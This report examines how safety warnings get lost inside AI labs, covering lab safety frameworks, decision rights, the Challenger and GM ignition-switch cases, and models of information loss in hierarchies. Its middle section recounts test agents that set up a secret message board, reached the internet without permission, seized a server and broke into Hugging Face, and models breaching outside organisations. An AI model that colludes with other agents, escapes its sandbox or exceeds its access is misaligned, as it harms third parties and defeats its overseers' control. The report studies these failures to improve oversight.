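# Organisational failures in AI labs: how safety information travels and how decisions are made

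## How AI labs make safety decisions

An organisational failure occurs in an AI lab when its staff know something that bears on safety and that knowledge does not change what the lab does. A lab here is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Staff test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network, and watch how models behave during training. A warning is any observation, test result or worry inside the lab that bears on whether its work is safe.

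Organisational failure is different from ignorance and bad intent. If nobody in the lab knew of the danger, because the tests missed it or nobody thought to look, the remedy is better science, and a reorganisation would do little. With bad intent, leaders understand the warning and do not care. Organisational failure can happen even when everyone involved is competent and well-meaning, so a lab can still release a model that one of its own engineers knew to be unsafe. In practice these categories overlap, since a chief executive who makes it known that bad news is unwelcome will end up ignorant partly by choice.

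Going ahead despite a warning is a failure when the lab's own standards called for a different decision and someone at the lab already had the knowledge that would have led to it. Not every unheeded warning fits this description. Some are false alarms, and leaders may weigh a real warning fairly and still decide to go ahead.

### The six steps a warning must pass

Before a warning changes anything, six things have to happen:

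1. Someone notices it: an odd line in a training log, or a test score well above what the team expected.
2. That person recognises that it matters, and does not write it off as a bug.
3. They report it to someone else.
4. Someone combines it with other evidence, which may sit with a different team.
5. A person with the authority to act decides what to do.
6. Staff carry the decision out.

A warning is lost if any step fails, so its overall odds can be poor even when the odds at each step are fairly good. If each of the six steps worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, only about 53 warnings in 100 would get through (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). This figure is only an illustration, because real steps are not independent and do not always come in this order. For example, an oddity may look important only after somebody compares it with another one.

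A lab can fail to follow its safety rules even when it wrote them itself and cares about safety. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own safety policy and found small lapses, which Anthropic (2026) lists in the policy's public history. The latest round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and nothing suggests otherwise.

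The rest of this report follows a warning through these six steps, then covers how outsiders can study lab decisions and what might fix them.

### Safety frameworks and the terms that go with them

Labs have set out part of how they make safety decisions in safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

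Most frameworks use decision gates, points at which training, internal use or release may go ahead only after someone approves it. To inform that decision, the approver may ask for a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that when Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, the team behind the model has to demonstrate that it has identified the risks, reduced them and judged the remaining risk acceptable. When a model launches, the lab publishes a system card describing the tests it ran and the safeguards it added, mostly to explain to outsiders a decision it has already made.

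Escalation means passing a warning to someone with more authority to act on it. Decision rights are the agreed rules for who may decide what, such as who may stop a training run. A lab can have good escalation but poor decision rights, so that warnings reach senior people quickly but the response is delayed while they work out who should decide.

### Who decides at three labs

OpenAI has set out its decision rights in the most detail. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company reviews the evidence on each new model within the framework's scope. The group assesses how dangerous the model's abilities are and whether the safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's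 chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can also make decisions without the group's participation, so the group has no ability to "filibuster", in the framework's wording.

The Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives. OpenAI (2025) dates it to May 2024 and says it oversees major model releases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026 written to meet Californian and European law, places the committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The committee can review decisions and require reports from the executives, and the board can reverse or replace a decision. But the Preparedness Framework does not require the committee's consent for a release. The chief executive's decision stands unless the board intervenes, which it can do only on matters it has heard about.

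Anthropic divides the roles differently and has changed them more often. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to having a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive responsible for implementing the policy. Under the second version, from October 2024, that officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model had crossed a capability threshold and whether it could be released.

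In February 2026 Anthropic completely rewrote the policy. It now relies on two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports estimate the risk from the company's models. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps both. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Risk Reports go further than system cards because Anthropic must also give its reasons for continuing development and release. The reports cover both the overall risk and the marginal risk, which is the risk that Anthropic's models add to that from other companies' models.

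That distinction determines who must approve the decision. GovAI reports that the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, in effect the argument that rivals have already made the world dangerous. The Trust is a body of outside trustees with the power to elect members of Anthropic's board. Since April 2026 it has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must now brief it regularly. These powers mostly concern the evidence. If a trustee distrusts a Risk Report, an outside review is useful at the fourth of the six steps, where a lab combines what its people know.

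Google DeepMind is the hardest of the three to describe, because it has several bodies whose public descriptions overlap. Its *Responsibility & Safety* page describes two. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility, chair the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. Shane Legg, a co-founder, leads the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, which works on extreme risks from future systems. AGI is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) adds a Launch Review forum, which approves model releases, and an AGI Futures Council, which advises on long-term questions but does not rule on launches. The Futures Council is made up of senior Google managers and board members of Alphabet, the parent company.

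None of these names appears in the governance section of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The framework assigns decisions to "the appropriate governance function", and its governance section is a single paragraph about clearly allocated responsibilities and escalation procedures. One published commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section "thin". An outside reader could not tell from that section which of the four bodies would receive a particular warning or which could stop a model, though internal documents may well make this clear to staff.

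### One model from training to release

OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help.

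During training, staff may test saved intermediate versions of the model if OpenAI's forecasts suggest that it could pose a severe risk before release. If the result is High, the company must tighten security around the model while development continues. If it is Critical, the written rule requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be adequate.

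When OpenAI published this rule in April 2025, it had no model near that level and expected to revise the framework before any model got there. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced preliminary evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might meet the Critical threshold. By then OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads also stayed paused until they could meet new security requirements, while others continued under the strictest controls. The revised framework was still only planned, so OpenAI may have reached its most serious threshold before finishing the rules for it, and it had to work out much of the procedure as it went.

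Suppose our model stays at High and training ends. Employees want to use it for their own work, often as an agent that writes and runs code with little supervision. Because the danger is in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards before large-scale internal use to protect against misalignment, which here means the model acting against its operators' intentions. If the danger were in biology, the framework would require safeguards against misuse, and only before external release.

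Google DeepMind also distinguishes between internal and external deployment. In September 2025, it began to require safety case reviews for large-scale internal rollouts as well as for external release. The current version of its policy applies this requirement to "high-risk internal deployments" of models that can greatly speed up or automate AI research. For models that outsiders could misuse, for example to make weapons, it requires the corresponding mitigations only before external deployment. The company reasons that background checks and access restrictions already address misuse by its staff. This is a fair argument about employees, but it does not cover a model that misbehaves without being asked to, so the company treats that risk separately.

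Labs apply their full safety procedure when they consider releasing a model. At OpenAI, staff first compile the results of automated tests into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for further testing, either by human experts who attack the model or by outside evaluators. A second document, the Safeguards Report, then lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. After reviewing both reports, the group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes other conditions, such as stronger safeguards. It is supposed to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive decides whether to release the model, the board committee can review that decision, and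 the company publishes its account of the tests.

This last gate is by far the most elaborate. That made sense for a long time, because models were weak enough that the main worry was what the public might do with them, and the public gets access only at release. Much of the risk now comes before release. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that the dangers of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, and acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run and every internal use in which models had access to tools. The model behind most of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a release gate would not have caught it.

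The legal documents also cover internal use less fully than release. OpenAI applies its Frontier Governance Framework to models it has deployed externally, and to internal ones only "in some cases", where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. Earlier checks are also a greater burden, because a check on training or internal use slows the research itself day after day, while a release review delays a product once, near the end. OpenAI put the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, and said that the accompanying security work had delayed its frontier research. A researcher who raises a warning in the middle of a training run is therefore asking for something disruptive, with less support from the written rules than at launch.

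## Scattered knowledge: when no one holds the whole picture

A researcher will raise a warning only if what they have seen looks dangerous. Often it does not, because another team has the facts that would reveal the danger. Each team then acts sensibly on what it knows, and the lab misses a danger that its staff collectively had enough evidence to recognise.

### How disasters incubate

Barry Turner, a sociologist at the University of Exeter, described this pattern in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He had studied the public inquiries into three major disasters and found that each disaster had been building up for years. One person's mistake, he argued, rarely brings down something that people believed to be secure. It takes time as well, and the resources of a large organisation. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, sets out the six stages of his model:

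1. An organisation has accepted beliefs about the hazards it faces and takes precautions to match.
2. Events that do not fit those beliefs accumulate, and people miss them or misread them. Turner called this the incubation period.
3. A triggering event reveals a gap in defences that everyone had thought secure.
4. The disaster begins.
5. People improvise a rescue and hurriedly change their understanding of what is going on.
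6. After an inquiry, the organisation revises its beliefs and precautions.

Turner gave several reasons why people overlook so much during the incubation period. They hold fixed beliefs, dismiss complaints from outsiders, or concentrate on a smaller problem (he called it a decoy) that hides a bigger one. In a complex situation they struggle to handle all the information. They break safety rules that are out of date or that they have never heard of. They are also reluctant to fear the worst, so they play down a danger as it emerges.

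Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, describes the same process in terms of information. People filter out the signals or fail to recognise them as warnings, nobody acts, and the problems grow until the organisation fails. Sometimes the information is spread across too many places. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Information Failures and Organizational Disasters* gives the example of the Firestone tyres on Ford Explorers, where nobody had all the information needed to see the whole situation and millions of tyres were eventually recalled. At Barings Bank, by contrast, people noticed the signals but did not act on them. Turner would also have separated these cases. He counted events as part of the incubation only if people had failed to notice or understand them. If the sole cause was a bad response to a recognised warning, he was more inclined to call it an accident.

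Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, pointed out a weakness in this kind of evidence. Investigators look only at systems that failed, and not at those with the same characteristics that did not. Odd events and scattered knowledge presumably also occur in organisations where nothing goes wrong, and inquiry reports cannot show how often.

### Structural secrecy

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure unintentionally hides knowledge from those who need it. She developed the idea from the Challenger disaster of January 1986, when a NASA space shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch because the O-rings, rubber-like seals in its booster rockets, had failed. The presidential commission that investigated portrayed managers as having knowingly taken a chance to launch on time. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan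 (2004) recalls that she expected to confirm this account, but changed her mind after studying more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators.

Everyone involved had known for years that O-rings were coming back damaged, but they didn't realise how serious this was. A flight would show damage, engineers would make a fix, and then several flights would come back clean. Sometimes the damage seemed to have a cause that was unlikely to recur. Once damage became frequent, people got used to it. NASA also had safety regulators independent of the engineers, but they inspected only occasionally and heard about a problem only if the engineers had already defined it as serious.

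Structural secrecy therefore also covers facts that reach everybody but can still mislead them, because the structure of their work affects how they interpret what they read. In Vaughan's best example, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at NASA's contractor, wrote a memo in 1985 warning of "catastrophe" if nobody fixed the boosters. The commission read this as a cry of alarm, but within NASA "catastrophe" was an official category for what would happen if a given part failed. More than 700 parts of the shuttle were in that category, so his colleagues saw the word all the time.

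### What pooling adds: a worked example

Suppose that the odds of a new model having some serious problem are 1 to 99, or 1%, before anyone looks. Three teams then each find one odd thing. Each oddity is four times as likely to appear in a model with the problem as in a model without it, a figure that statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule gives the new odds as the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

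- One team alone: 1/99 × 4 = 4/99, which is a probability of 4/103, or about 4%.
- All three together: 1/99 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/99, which is a probability of 64/163, or about 39%.

A team that keeps quiet about a 4% chance of a problem isn't being careless. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 models have the problem, and each oddity shows up in 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Any one team will see its oddity in 8 of the bad models and 198 of the 990 sound ones, so if it raised the alarm every time, it would be wrong 198 times out of 206. All three oddities appear together in only about 5 of the bad models and 8 of the sound ones. A lab that investigated whenever it knew of all three would be right about two times in five, which is a very good rate if the problem is serious and checking takes little work.

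If the lab tells its teams to report only estimates above 10%, nobody reports anything. If three teams each report "about 4%", a manager might average the estimates and get 4% again. All three estimates start from the same 1%, so the manager has to divide each by 1% to recover its factor of 4, then multiply the factors. This is much easier if the teams describe what they saw instead of summarising how worried they are.

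The multiplication also requires the pieces of evidence to be independent. Among models with the problem, and among models without it, one oddity must not make another more or less likely. If three teams have all read the same faulty log, they have only one piece of evidence, and the answer stays at about 4%. Real findings usually partly overlap, and working out how much takes someone who can see all of them.

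Pooling can also reassure people. If two teams find their oddities and the third looks and finds nothing, its clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1/4 (20% divided by 80%), which brings the probability back down to 4%.

### The General Motors ignition switch

Labels can stop people from pooling what they know, as happened at General Motors (GM) with the ignition switch of the Chevrolet Cobalt and several related cars. The switch turned so easily that a heavy key ring or a driver's knee could knock it out of the Run position while the car was moving. This would stall the engine and disable the power steering, power brakes and airbags. The defect caused more than a dozen deaths, and GM took about a decade to recall the cars.

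GM hired Anton Valukas, a lawyer, to find out why it had taken so long, and his team interviewed more than 230 witnesses. GM's engineers had known about the stalls since the Cobalt went into production, but they treated them as a matter of "customer convenience". Valukas summarised their view as "something annoying but not particularly problematic" (GM Authority, 2014). They had not understood that the airbags would not deploy if the switch was out of position. According to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*, one of the programme's quality managers experienced a moving stall himself and still considered it a matter of convenience.

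Because of this label, committees debated whether each possible fix was worth the money, which is a reasonable question about an annoyance. Valukas (2014) told the Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* that this focus on cost came from the failure to recognise a safety defect.

GM even had a committee that should have caught the mistake. It brought together engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle so that somebody would recognise when a problem in one part affected another. Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, describes a presentation to that committee on 1 March 2005 with two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. The committee had a suitable range of people, but they were discussing the problem as an inconvenience, so they had little reason to ask about airbags.

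Meanwhile, other GM staff were looking into Cobalt crashes in which the airbags had not deployed. They began to recognise this problem in 2007, worked out in 2009 that the airbags depended on the car's power mode, and took another four years to connect the power mode to the switch. Tim Murphy, the chairman, gave these dates at the hearing printed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016). GM's own databases held information that would have helped.

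An outsider made the connection much sooner. Keith Young, a Wisconsin state trooper, investigated a 2006 Cobalt crash that killed two teenage girls. CBS News reported that he found the switch in the accessory position and the airbags undeployed, then found five complaints. He had far less information than GM, but he had seen both the switch position and the undeployed airbags, and he had no reason to think of a stall as a convenience issue.

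One engineer made the fault harder to trace. He had approved the original switch, which was far below GM's own specification, and in 2006 he authorised a stronger one without changing the part number. Investigators saw that crash data differed sharply before and after the 2008 model year, even though the records showed the same switch in all the cars. When GM's safety engineers asked him about it, he said he had never changed the switch. In 2013 an expert working for a victim's family took two switches apart and compared them, which nobody at GM had done in more than seven years of investigation. GM took another ten months to order the recall.

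Valukas found no cover-up, and his account closely fits Turner's model, including a fixed belief and outsiders who were ignored. But GM commissioned his report, and critics think it was too lenient on the company. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, wrote to him that GM's top management had regarded stalling as a safety defect and that he had left out material showing this. Clarence Ditlow, the group's director, told Time that carmakers had issued more than 300 safety recalls for stalling between 1966 and 2013.

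The wording of GM's notices to dealers gives the critics some support. A notice from February 2005 mentioned the potential for a stall. After rejecting the fixes, GM sent a bulletin that left the word out, because "stall" was a "hot" word that might suggest a more serious safety issue. Somebody at GM therefore understood that the classification obscured a possible safety problem. Turner himself had written that powerful groups specify which hazards an organisation recognises. The engineers' ignorance about the airbags seems to have been real, but at least some of their colleagues also found the mild label useful.

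### The Hugging Face incident, date by date

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, independently examined the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's report gives enough dates to show who knew what as the danger grew.

Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board that agents had created on an internal server. OpenAI had not meant the agents to communicate with one another. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. So about six weeks before the break-in, the team had two of the most important facts. OpenAI's chronology does not identify the team or anyone it told.

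On 27 June, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to an agent scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and found that the agents were using the server both as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. They knew about the message board, but did not know that agents had taken administrator-level control of the server the day before.

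The server went down late on 4 July under the volume of the agents' activity, and an alert followed on 5 July. This time responders found the administrator-level compromise. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and over two days closed the weaknesses they had identified. But OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not know about the message board, which their on-call staff had found eight days earlier, or appreciate the significance of the agents' communications.

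Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. As far as those leaders knew, an unusual kind of attacker had exploited flaws in some software, and staff had since dealt with them and reported one to the software's developer. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again and started a new message board.

The breach of Hugging Face's systems ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it, but OpenAI did not. On 16 July Hugging Face announced a security incident, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company, only as a customer, to ask whether its own data had been affected. Hugging Face had evidence of the attack and OpenAI had records of the agents behind it, but neither company realised that the two were connected.

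On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity from an ExploitGym run, but staff still saw no link with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. It had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the outside account where the agents kept their files. Any one of these matches might have had an innocent explanation, but together they were enough for OpenAI to tell Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible. OpenAI went public on 21 July.

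### How much of this needed hindsight

OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", "some early signals identified in this report could have ...". The qualification deserves to be taken seriously. Turner warned against judging decision-makers too harshly by what people learned later, and Vaughan found that the Challenger commission had made this mistake when reading documents. The commission reported that Leon Ray, a NASA technician, had called the booster design "unacceptable" in 1977. Ray had actually written that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, and his memo listed changes that would make it acceptable. He later joined the team that carried them out.

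A fairer test is whether, leaving aside later events, staff should have responded differently on each date given the facts they had and the rules they worked under.

The May observation easily passes that test. Internet access was disallowed, so the team could tell something was wrong without foreseeing an attack on another company. Somebody responsible for containment should have heard about it.

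The decision of 27 June is harder to judge. Network scanning is roughly what one expects in a hacking test, so the alert alone was weak evidence. But responders had also found the board and the stepping stone, neither of which was part of the test. It is unclear whether they knew about the disallowed internet access in May. Knowing about it would have given them more reason to see the board as part of a wider pattern of agents working together to get out. If they didn't know, letting the run continue was a poor but understandable decision.

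On 5 July the leaders lacked a fact that their own on-call staff already had, and it would have changed their understanding of the problem. Removing a shared password, blocking vulnerable parts of the server and limiting what agents could request were sensible responses to compromised software. These measures did less about the agents' tendency to cooperate on getting around restrictions, and some of the agents that built the new board on 8 July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board was running. GM's engineers had similarly worked on the problem as they had labelled it.

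Fuller knowledge might not have prevented the breach. The leaders might have learned about the board and restarted the evaluations anyway, and the agents later used a flaw that nobody had known about. The leaders would have needed hindsight to predict that the agents would attack Hugging Face in particular, but not to keep the evaluations paused for another week.

Scattered knowledge is only part of the explanation. Months earlier, two employees had emailed executives about poor monitoring of models during tests, without success, according to a New York Times story that DT Next republished as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. Those executives had the general warning, even if they lacked the details. OpenAI has since introduced new escalation rules.

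### Anthropic's breaches

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, in incidents going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations were misconfigured (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Anthropic's disclosure came at least three months after the earliest incident, whereas OpenAI announced its breach of Hugging Face within ten days.

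The longer gap does not show that Anthropic was worse at passing on warnings. DT Next reports that Anthropic, like Google and Meta, was unaware of the attacks while they were happening. If so, its failure came earlier. Staff wrongly believed that the test environment was closed, and nobody noticed what the models were doing, so there were no warnings to combine. At OpenAI, several groups had noticed something, and investigators could also compare their own records with an incident that Hugging Face had publicly announced.

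The comparison is loose, because little is public about who at Anthropic had seen what before 30 July. Still, better communication between teams would have helped OpenAI in June, whereas Anthropic first needed someone to check that its test environments were sealed off.

### Sharing and secrecy

The simplest way to bring scattered knowledge together would be to let everyone in a lab see everything. AI labs have partly done this. The field grew out of universities, where researchers discuss their work openly, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have kept some of that culture to attract staff and encourage new ideas.

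A Reuters investigation of November 2026, republished by NDTV as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, shows the risks. Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that staff had raised concerns about its security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Much of its research documentation was on GitHub and Slack. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred some intruders, but AI agents can now search through that much material.

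Several incidents at OpenAI support these worries. In 2023 an outsider got into the company's Slack channels and took details about its GPT-4 model. In July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into employees' ChatGPT accounts and from there reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. In October US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an AI tool meant for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

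OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain the model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. It has also restricted access to sensitive research. In a 3 November statement reproduced by Mediafax, it announced another round of internal security work and said it would bring in outside researchers to test its defences.

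Tighter access makes it harder for one team to find another's evidence by chance. Someone who does not know that a colleague has seen disallowed internet access cannot ask for the details, and a lab that divides its staff into sealed compartments deliberately creates structural secrecy. Employees worried about spies may therefore want to tighten the same permissions that employees worried about missed warnings want to loosen.

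Still, open access did not help OpenAI much in the summer of 2026. The company was using the shared repository in July, but its leaders did not know about a message board that their own responders had found. Open access helps only when people have a reason to look something up. Three people also told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes, which are closed environments for testing models. Employees often modified these tools and did not always test the changes for security problems. A researcher could have had full access to a sandbox's code and still wrongly assumed that somebody had checked it. OpenAI says that it now reviews the security of these tools regularly.

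This makes the trade-off less severe than it first appears. To combine evidence, a lab has to get specific observations to the right person, and most of those observations are not secrets a rival would pay for. In the worked example, each team could have written two sentences about what it saw and how often a sound model would do the same, without mentioning model weights or training methods. The main exception is a report on how models escape from a test environment, which would also interest an attacker, so only a few people, each with wide access, should combine such reports.

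A lab that takes this route will depend more on its reporting lines, because engineers who can no longer browse one another's work have to rely on someone else, in most companies a manager, to pass on what matters.

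## How bad news is lost on its way up a hierarchy

Managers cannot pass on everything they hear. A chief executive who read every report of odd model behaviour would have time for nothing else, and most of the reports would turn out to be bugs. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), the economist Anthony Downs assumes that the leaders of large organisations have little time, can consider only a few issues at once, and can absorb only a limited amount of data about each. Their subordinates therefore have to choose what to pass on, and will sometimes hold back an important report.

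### What each layer saves and what it costs

Suppose a lab's staff file 1,000 reports in a year and 10 of them are real warnings. Each layer of management passes on 80% of the real warnings it receives and 10% of the false alarms.

| | Real warnings | False alarms | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed by staff | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| After one layer | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| After two layers | 6.4 | 9.9 | 39% |
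| After three layers | 5.1 | 1.0 | 84% |

Leaders above three layers of hierarchy have about six reports to read and can trust most of them. But about half of the real warnings never reach these leaders, and they cannot tell this from the reports they receive.

Each extra layer is a worse trade-off than the one before. The first removes about 450 false alarms for every real warning it loses, the second about 56, and the third only 7. The third layer only spares the leaders nine false alarms a year, which they could probably read in an afternoon.

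Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, analysed the same trade-off for projects that a firm might approve. In their hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, so adding levels lets fewer bad projects through but blocks more good ones. In their committee, every member reviews every project, and a project goes ahead if enough members support it.

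We can apply their committee to the 1,000 reports. If the same three managers all read every report, and any two of them can send one up, the leaders get 9.0 real warnings and 28 false alarms. That is about seven more false alarms for each extra real warning, compared with the chain of three layers. Leaving aside the managers' time, the committee does better if missing a real warning is more than seven times as bad for the lab as looking into a false one. If any one manager can send a report up, the leaders get 9.9 real warnings but also 268 false alarms.

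The committee's drawback is that it takes more of the managers' time. They read 3,000 reports between them, compared with about 1,120 in the chain, where each of the upper two managers sees only what the one below has passed on.

Sah and Stiglitz assume that everyone judges equally well and that one person's mistakes are independent of another's. Managers with the same training probably share some blind spots. If so, the second and third layers lose fewer warnings than the table suggests, because the first layer has already dropped the ones they would have missed. The committee also gains less from its extra readers.

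### Losses that compound

Gordon Tullock's *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) and Downs's *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) both describe how information and orders degrade a little at every level of a hierarchy. These losses compound, as they do over the six steps that a warning must pass. If each of six layers loses 10% of the information it receives, 53% reaches the top, and if each loses 20%, only 26% does.

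Downs attributed the losses to officials' self-interest. He described climbers, who want promotion; conservers, who want to keep what they have and fear change; and zealots, who push a favourite policy. All of them have reasons to adjust what they tell a superior, and Downs thought that in many common conditions the adjustments add up instead of cancelling out. The people at the top of a tall hierarchy may then have a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. Officials also reinterpret orders on the way down, so even a clear decision to restrict a model could be weaker by the time it reaches the engineers who carry it out.

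Downs was writing about government departments, universities and other bodies whose output nobody buys in a market. He explicitly excluded General Motors as a whole but included company departments whose work no market can value, such as public relations at Chevrolet. A lab's safety team fits that description quite well.

The 53% figure assumes that every layer loses the same share of information, independently of the others, and that no layer recovers any. In practice, managers leave out what seems least important rather than dropping information at random, so the missing tenth may be trivial, or it may be the one strange result that nobody could explain. A single manager can also block a report completely, however well the other five layers work. But a good manager who asks questions and compares reports from several teams can pass on more than any one of those teams knew.

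The evidence that people in hierarchies are badly informed is stronger than the evidence for any particular rate of information loss. *Hierarchy and Information*, a World Bank working paper by Rogger and Somani, compared public officials' beliefs with objective data and found that 49% of the officials were wrong by at least half of the true figure. Briefing officials reduced their errors by a quarter of a standard deviation, a modest improvement. The study measured what officials believed, so it cannot show at which layer of the hierarchy information was lost.

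Downs suggested that leaders check what they hear by setting up duplicate channels, or by bypassing the layers in between and talking to people lower down. He acknowledged that both look inefficient, but considered them necessary. In the example with 10% losses, a second, independent chain of six layers raises the chance that a report arrives by at least one route from 53% to 78%. Skipping three of the six layers in a single chain raises it to 73%. The second chain is much less useful if both chains begin with the same test results or go through the same vice-president.

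Leaders can also correct for a known bias. If a manager always reports half the estimated risk, a leader who knows this can double the reported figure. But this doesn't help if the manager never sends a report, and a manager who expects the correction can change the figure to offset it.

### What a biased adviser can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much an adviser can convey to a listener who knows exactly how biased the adviser is. In the model, the adviser reports only a range in which the truth lies, and a larger bias makes the report less precise.

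In the simplest version, a manager knows how safe a new model is on a scale from 0 (very dangerous) to 1 (very safe), and every value is equally likely. The leaders learn about its safety only from the manager. They choose how freely to deploy the model, also from 0 to 1, and want their choice to match the true safety value. The manager wants the choice to be higher than that value by *b*, the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the leaders' choice and the choice that side wanted. The manager's messages affect these losses only through the leaders' choice, and nobody can check whether the messages are true.

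Exact reports cannot work here, because if the leaders believed the manager's figure, the manager would add *b* to it. The leaders would expect this and subtract *b*, so the manager would add more. A rough message such as "low", "middling" or "high" can still be credible, because exaggerating by one category may overshoot the estimate the manager wants the leaders to reach by more than the honest category falls short of it.

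To find the categories, suppose two neighbouring ranges meet at a point *a*, and the lower has width *w* and the upper has width *w′*. The leaders respond to each message by choosing the middle of its range, which is *a* − *w*/2 for the lower range and *a* + *w′*/2 for the upper. When the true value is exactly *a*, the manager must be indifferent between the two messages, so the manager's preferred choice, *a* + *b*, must lie halfway between the leaders' two responses. That gives *w′* = *w* + 4*b*, so each range is 4*b* wider than the one below it.

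With *N* ranges, these extra widths add up to 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. They have to fit on a scale of length 1 and leave some room for the lowest range. The largest possible number of distinct messages is therefore the largest *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1:

- With a bias of 1/20, three messages give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so the manager can convey at most three.
- With a bias of 1/4, two messages give exactly 1, which is too much. Only one message is left, and it tells the leaders nothing. The same is true of any larger bias.

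This is the best case, because any smaller number of messages is also an equilibrium, according to the general theorem in lecture slides from Columbia University. The leaders may therefore ignore the manager altogether, in which case the manager has no reason to say anything useful.

For a bias of 1/20, the three ranges run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47, and from 0.47 to 1. A manager who wants the model to seem safe can report serious danger fairly precisely, because the leaders have no reason to think it invented. But the most reassuring message has to cover more than half of the scale, so leaders who hear it choose 0.73 even if the true value is 0.5.

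The leaders know about the manager's bias, so on average it doesn't mislead them, but they still know less than the manager does. Their average squared error is 0.016, compared with 0.083 if they had heard nothing. If they had let the manager decide, the decision would always have been off by 0.05, a squared error of only 0.0025. This is a good argument for letting people close to the evidence decide when leaders and managers disagree only slightly.

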